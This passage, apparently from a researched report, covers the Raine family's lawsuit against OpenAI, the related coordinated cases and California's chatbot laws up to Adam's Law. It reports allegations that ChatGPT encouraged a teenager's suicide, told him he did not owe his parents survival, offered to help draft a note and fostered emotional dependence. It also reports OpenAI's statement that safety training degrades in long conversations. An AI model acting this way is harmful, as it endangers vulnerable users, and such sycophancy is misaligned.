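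The lawyers say that after the February change, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. His crisis was also deepening at the same time, so the timing cannot show that the new rules caused the increase. The lawyers' comparison of the rules with particular replies is better evidence. When Adam worried about his parents blaming themselves, ChatGPT acknowledged his pain, told him he did not owe them survival and offered to help him write to them. The lawyers say this follows the Model Spec's pattern of sympathy, reassurance and continued conversation. The reply does match that pattern in tone, but its content broke the rule against encouraging self-harm, so OpenAI could argue that the model failed to follow its instructions.

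### OpenAI's response

OpenAI published a blog post on the day the Raines sued, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported. The company wrote that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might first point a user to a suicide hotline but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

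The Raines' lawyers treated the post as an admission that OpenAI had known of a dangerous flaw and kept GPT-4o on the market. They also called the explanation a distraction from the rule changes, and said that ChatGPT had often given Adam no warning even at the start of a conversation. The post helps them show that the danger was foreseeable, but it does not establish when OpenAI learned of the problem or whether the problem explains the replies Adam received.

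In its formal answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that his full chat history showed recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors from several years before he used the chatbot. It said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI cited its terms of use, which require a parent's consent for users under 18 and forbid anyone to use ChatGPT for self-harm or evade its safeguards. It argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his misuse of the product.

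Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts would not by themselves defeat the case, because his parents need to prove only that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death. But those thoughts make it harder to show that he would otherwise have lived. The referrals are OpenAI's best evidence that it took some care, though a jury could give them little weight if ChatGPT also supplied the information the Raines describe. The terms of use look like a weaker defense, because product liability covers uses a maker can reasonably foresee, and Altman had publicly acknowledged that teenagers used ChatGPT as a therapist.

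OpenAI also added parental controls to ChatGPT in late September 2025. Parents could link their account to their teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and turn off features such as memory. OpenAI said it would notify linked parents if it detected signs that a teenager might be in acute distress. It also announced a system to estimate users' ages and give those who appeared to be under 18 a more restricted version, and it set up a council of outside advisers on well-being.

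The Raines' lawyers called these changes cosmetic. Parents had to find the controls and turn them on, and a *Washington Post* reporter got around them within minutes. The lawyers also said the controls did not alert parents when a child discussed suicide, a claim that conflicts with OpenAI's description of its notifications. They noted that none of the council's eight members specialized in suicide prevention. On October 14, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns and could now relax most of the restrictions. The lawyers objected that minors could still use GPT-4o.

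### The coordinated cases

In early November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey. Four of the seven had died by suicide, according to Fortune (2025). The suits made similar allegations about GPT-4o, including that OpenAI released it despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and too eager to please.

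The lawyers in those cases asked California's courts to coordinate them with the Raine case. Coordination puts similar suits under one judge, who decides their common legal questions, but each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative. OpenAI supported the request, while Matthew Raine and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on February 3, 2026, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which covers 12 cases as JCCP 5431. Murphy also halted the cases until a coordination trial judge took over, so no one could file motions about evidence or challenge the complaints in the meantime. The Raines had the most to lose from a delay because they had sued more than two months before the November plaintiffs.

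The suits came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties, according to Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*. They are now coordinated in San Francisco under Judge Ethan Schulman. By August 2026, Microsoft was also a defendant, and Schulman had appointed four co-lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

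In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced its parental controls. Like Adam, Mathias first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. His father said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. There were 33 coordinated cases by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

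OpenAI also faces suits outside the coordinated proceeding. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against the company, using the same outside lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix observed that many of the claims resemble those the states had brought against Meta.

A central dispute before Schulman is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, as Character Technologies had argued about its app. The families answer that they are suing over design choices, such as building emotional intimacy with users. They can cite Judge Conway's ruling that Character.AI was a product for claims about its design. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* predicted that plaintiffs would press that argument against other software companies.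 But Conway was a federal judge applying Florida law, so Schulman need not follow her. Even if ChatGPT were ruled a service, the families could still argue that OpenAI was negligent.

The First Amendment could also decide the outcome, according to legal experts cited in the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025). If ChatGPT's replies count as protected speech, the families would have more trouble holding OpenAI liable for the content of those replies than for missing age checks or parental alerts. As of early December 2026, no ruling on the product question had been reported in the coordinated cases, and a trial date for the Raine case was unconfirmed.

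## How the cases were used, from the final votes of 2025 to Adam's Law

### Padilla's letter to the legislature

On August 27, 2025, the day after the Raines sued OpenAI, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about their son, Adam. In the letter, published by Senator Steve Padilla's office (2025), he described a boy who hoped to become a doctor and repeated the most serious allegations in the complaint. He attributed some of them to court filings but stated as fact that ChatGPT had coached Adam on suicide methods. He also wrote that OpenAI had said its safeguards were inadequate, but in the statement he quoted, the company said only that they can become less reliable in long conversations.

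TechNet had been asking since April to limit SB 243 to chatbots designed for companionship, which would probably have left out ChatGPT. Padilla answered that Adam's story made it "not only appropriate but also necessary" for the bill to keep covering general-purpose chatbots that people regularly use as companions. Sewell's death could not support that argument, because either definition would have covered Character.AI.

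The final law kept the broad definition from July. It exempts customer service bots, internal business tools, some video game characters and stand-alone voice devices, but not ChatGPT. TechNet complained in September that the bill still covered general-purpose models. Legislative staff wrote in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots. But the definition names no product, so an operator could argue in court that its chatbot is not "capable of meeting a user's social needs".

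### What changed in SB 243 by September 4

Padilla's letter still listed a rule against "addictive engagement patterns" among the bill's terms. Eight days later the rule was gone. The floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) sets out the amended text, which differed from the July 3 version as follows:

| Subject | July 3 text | September 4 text |
|---|---|---|
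| Engagement | Reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more use | No rule |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | For every user, at the start and every three hours | At the start, if a reasonable person would be misled; for known minors, always, with a reminder every three hours that also suggests a break |
| Suicide protocol | Required, with details published | Kept |
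| Annual report | How often the operator detected suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the operator referred users to crisis services, and what protocols it had |
| Outside audits | Regular, with a public summary | None |
| Sexual content | No rule | For known minors, reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct |
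| Right to sue | For anyone with an actual injury | Kept |

The change to the annual report, which operators must file from July 1, 2027, matters because a count of referrals measures only how often a company pointed users to help. It does not show how often the company's chatbot brought up suicide, which was among both families' allegations. Under the final rule, the many referrals that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam could have improved the company's figures.

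The amendments split the bill's supporters. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support. It objected to the loss of audits, the new exemptions, the late start for reporting and protections for minors that applied only when an operator knew a user's age, and called what remained "little more than value signaling". Common Sense Media also withdrew, according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. The Transparency Coalition kept supporting the bill. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, came to favour SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064, while TechNet still opposed both bills. Lima-Strong also reported, citing two people briefed on the matter, that Newsom's office had consulted on the final amendments.

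### The Meta report and the rule on sexual content

The limits on sexual content appeared three weeks after Reuters reported on Meta's rules for chatbots talking with children. The documents from 2025 do not establish a connection, though the timing suggests one. The floor analysis discusses Sewell's and Adam's deaths and quotes Mark Zuckerberg on AI companions, but it does not mention the Reuters report. *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*, a release from Senator Steve Padilla's office when the bill passed, lists protection from sexual content first among the bill's safeguards. It describes Sewell's "romantic, sexual, and emotional relationship" with a chatbot but does not mention Meta.

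The new rule may have had other causes. Garcia had told an Assembly committee in July that a chatbot groomed her son, and AB 1064 also targeted sexual conversations with children. The rule also poorly addressed the conduct Reuters had reported. Meta's document had allowed "romantic or sensual" written conversations, while SB 243 addressed images and direct statements that a minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. A chatbot could have carried on much of the role-play that Reuters described, or that Garcia alleged, without clearly breaking the rule.

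In January 2026, Padilla proposed SB 300, which would have tightened the rule by requiring operators to prevent such material outright instead of taking reasonable measures. Senate Judiciary Committee staff wrote in *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) that the proposal came in the wake of reporting on Meta's internal policy. They also cited sexually explicit chatbots from Elon Musk's xAI and OpenAI's plan to allow erotica for adults. The Reuters report therefore helped justify the 2026 proposal, but any influence it had on the 2025 amendment remains a guess.

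### The campaign for AB 1064

By September, AB 1064 had dropped its state board for sorting AI products by risk. The final version, described in the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), covered only companion chatbots. Operators could not offer one to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of harmful behaviour, ranging from encouraging self-harm to excessive sycophancy, which meant putting agreement with the child above accuracy or safety.

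The bill defined a companion chatbot as one that remembered personal details to keep the user engaged, asked unprompted questions about emotions, and sustained a dialogue about personal matters. Staff wrote that this definition covered the version of ChatGPT that had allegedly coached Adam.

Supporters based their argument on the two lawsuits. A coalition that included Common Sense Media summarized both complaints in its letter, usually with the word "allegedly", but then called the deaths "the direct result of design choices", which no court had found. The coalition also called them the first known deaths of their kind. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, had died in November 2023, before either boy, and her family later sued over her conversations with Character.AI chatbots. For its claims about sexual content, the coalition relied on its own tests of Meta AI and other chatbots.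 The letter, as quoted in the analysis, does not mention Meta's internal rules.

On October 6, the Raines and 153 other parents called on Newsom to sign AB 1064 and a second bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom to Sign Kids’ Online Safety* (2025). The parents attributed their children's deaths to social media or AI, so not all of the cases necessarily involved chatbots. Bauer-Kahan had held a press conference with other parents and young people on September 26. It is unconfirmed whether Garcia took part in either event. Attorney General Rob Bonta also backed AB 1064.

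Opponents, led by CCIA, argued that AB 1064 would amount to a ban on general-purpose AI for minors. They said a chatbot's ordinary advice on healthy eating could encourage a child's eating disorder if the chatbot had no information about the disorder. They also asked whether a chatbot would have to tell a seven-year-old the truth about Santa Claus. On September 19, CCIA (2025) and its allies asked Newsom to veto the bill.

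The Santa Claus example is minor, but the objection behind it is serious. A language model can produce so many different replies that an operator would struggle to show that none of the six behaviours was foreseeable. OpenAI had just acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The bill's supporters saw this as a reason to keep such a product from children, while its opponents took it to mean that no current chatbot could meet the bill's standard. Under the bill's definition, though, a company could have avoided the ban by giving minors a version without, say, the unprompted emotional questions.

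### The votes and Newsom's decisions

The Assembly passed SB 243 by 59–1, and the Senate approved the final text 33–3 the next day. AB 1064 passed the Senate 31–6 on September 10 and then the Assembly 60–8. Three Assembly members who had opposed AB 1064 in June, including Diane Dixon, voted for it this time. In the meantime, the Senate had narrowed the bill and the Raines had sued, but it is unclear from the votes alone which of these changed the members' minds.

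Newsom announced both decisions on October 13. In a statement on SB 243 and 15 other bills, he cited "truly horrific and tragic examples" of young people harmed by unregulated technology as a reason for limits. *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (California Governor's Office, 2025) links to signing messages for two other bills but not for SB 243.

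In his veto message, he referred to "a handful of disturbing instances" and, as in his statement on the signings, named neither boy. He called the conduct that AB 1064 targeted "abhorrent", but wrote that the bill's restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that adolescents had to learn how to use AI safely and judge what it produces. He promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

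That reasoning closely followed the industry's. It did not address whether companies could offer minors a chatbot without the features in AB 1064's definition. Newsom also overstated what SB 243 required. He wrote that operators had to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material, but the bill required only reasonable measures against certain kinds of it.

Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed to see Governor Newsom side with Big Tech" over bereaved families. She told Axios, in *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), that AB 1064 had targeted the most harmful features, including erotica and addictive engagement, and would have allowed educational tools. She added she was open to talks with the governor's staff. Padilla, who had supported AB 1064 alongside his own bill, said SB 243 would be the "bedrock" for further regulation.

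### Maria Raine's testimony in April 2026

Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks responded to Newsom's promise with two nearly identical bills, SB 1119 in the Senate and AB 2023 in the Assembly. On April 20, 2026, Maria Raine testified for SB 1119 before the Senate's privacy and technology committee. Minutes earlier, she had spoken for SB 903, Padilla's bill to stop chatbots from acting as therapists.

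On SB 903, she drew on her work as a licensed clinical social worker. She told members that she screens clients for suicide risk before every session and has a duty to intervene when one discloses a plan. She said ChatGPT had alerted nobody. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026), she also said the family believed Adam would never have become suicidal without ChatGPT. That is hard to establish because Adam's own messages mention earlier suicidal thoughts. Her comparison with a therapist's duties does not depend on that belief, because even if his suicidal thoughts came first, she could still ask why a product that received them had no duty to act.

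For SB 1119, she described how her son had gone from using ChatGPT for schoolwork to treating it as his closest companion. She told members that any parent whose child used it for homework "could be sitting where I am today". She connected her account to the bill's crisis protocol, parental controls, time limits, limits on sycophancy and public system for reporting incidents. She said "OpenAI killed my son" but, like Garcia in 2025, did not mention the pending lawsuit.

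The opponents who followed her did not dispute her account. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) said the bill's category of psychological harm to "a reasonable child" was hard to apply to everyone under 18. She also worried that audits and published risk assessments would expose confidential information. Robert Boykin of TechNet objected that companies were still building systems to comply with SB 243, that "excessively sycophantic" was too subjective, and that fixed time limits did not suit schoolwork tools. Both groups opposed the bill unless it was amended.

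Senator Kelly Seyarto called what he had heard "abhorrent" but would not support the bill that day because he feared its private right of action would encourage frivolous suits. The committee still approved it 7–0. Bauer-Kahan said that week that Adam's case was "not an edge case; it is a warning", according to *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, from Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's office.

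### How OpenAI came to support the bill

MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* reported that after the veto, AB 1064's supporters turned to a ballot measure, which would have let voters enact rules without the governor's signature. In early 2026, Common Sense Media joined with OpenAI on a measure covering age checks, risk assessments, content limits, privacy and audits. Child safety and civil society groups objected that a company should not write its own rules, and Children Now, an advocacy group, said the measure had "numerous loopholes". Common Sense Media and OpenAI put it on hold. In April, CalChamber told senators that the legislature was a better place for the debate than the ballot.

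The Assembly privacy committee's staff said SB 1119 built on the ballot measure's framework, so the law named after Adam Raine grew partly out of a proposal by OpenAI, the company his parents were suing. OpenAI was not listed as a supporter or opponent for the July 1 hearing, although TechNet, which counts it as a member, still opposed the bill unless amended. By the time of the signing, OpenAI supported the bill, saying that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). OpenAI's support does not settle whether the law is weak, since legislators added restrictions after the ballot effort stopped.

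The committee's staff also used the lawsuits differently from their predecessors in 2025. They still listed deaths and attacks in which chatbots had allegedly played a part, and reprinted some of Adam's last exchange with ChatGPT. But they cited Judge Conway's order in the Garcia case to argue that the First Amendment might not protect a chatbot's output. They wrote that she had "rejected" Character.AI's free-speech defence. That overstates her ruling, which left the company free to raise the defence again.

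Some of the summer's amendments suited both sides. Advocates wanted the bill to ban simulated intimacy, and staff suggested borrowing from a New York bill that built on AB 1064. The industry wanted to replace "excessively sycophantic" with a list of specific forbidden conduct. The final text dropped that phrase and added bans on simulating romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of a child and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The ban on claims of special understanding fits the testimony of Maria Raine, who had quoted a reply in which ChatGPT claimed to know Adam better than his brother did, but staff's advice about the New York bill is the better-documented source.

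Other changes eased the burden on operators. The final bill requires audits every two years instead of annually and drops punitive damages. The June version required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm. Now an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm can choose between notifying a linked parent and giving the child direct access to a crisis line. It must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed or died because of the conversations. Lecher's summary that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm is therefore too broad.

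The Senate had passed the bill 39–0 before the July hearing, and the Assembly passed it 64–4. In *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, Matthew and Maria Raine called the bill "a serious and much needed step forward". Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026.

### What returned from AB 1064

Adam's Law revived most of AB 1064's list of harmful behaviours but changed what operators must do about them. AB 1064 would have kept a companion chatbot from children if it was foreseeably capable of any of them. Under Adam's Law, an operator may offer the chatbot if it takes "reasonable measures" to prevent them. This answers Newsom's objection, because a single bad reply does not by itself make the product illegal for minors. It also gives companies room to argue that they did enough. The text published by CalMatters (2026) compares with the vetoed bill as follows:

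| AB 1064 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating | Largely kept |
| Offering therapy without professional supervision, or discouraging a child from seeking help | No attempts to diagnose or treat, except by regulated medical devices; no discouraging a child from raising concerns with a professional or suitable adult |
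| Encouraging harm to others or illegal activity | Harm to others kept, if physical or severely emotional; no general rule on illegal activity |
| Erotic or sexually explicit interactions | Narrower ban on obscene matter and sexual abuse material, plus a new ban on romantic interest |
| Excessive sycophancy | Excessive praise or flattery out of proportion to the context |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety | No discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child must return often |

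Adam's Law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, not AB 1064's, so an operator cannot avoid the law just by stopping its chatbot from asking unprompted emotional questions. Operators must use age signals from devices and app stores or apply the child protections to everyone. The law also brings back the outside audits that legislators had cut from SB 243.

Its default settings, which only a parent can change, limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. The daily limit is a little over half of Adam's average by March 2025. The defaults also turn off memory of past conversations, but users aged 16 and over can have it if the operator has controls to keep its safeguards from weakening. That condition addresses the problem OpenAI described on the day the Raines sued.

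Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over failures in the crisis protocol, default settings, notices and limits on harmful replies. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

Most of these duties begin on July 1, 2027. The attorney general must open a public complaint system by January 1, 2028, and the first audits of existing chatbots are due by January 1, 2029. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's separate rules for known minors, and apparently sets no later date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on January 1, so those rules may lapse six months before their replacements begin.
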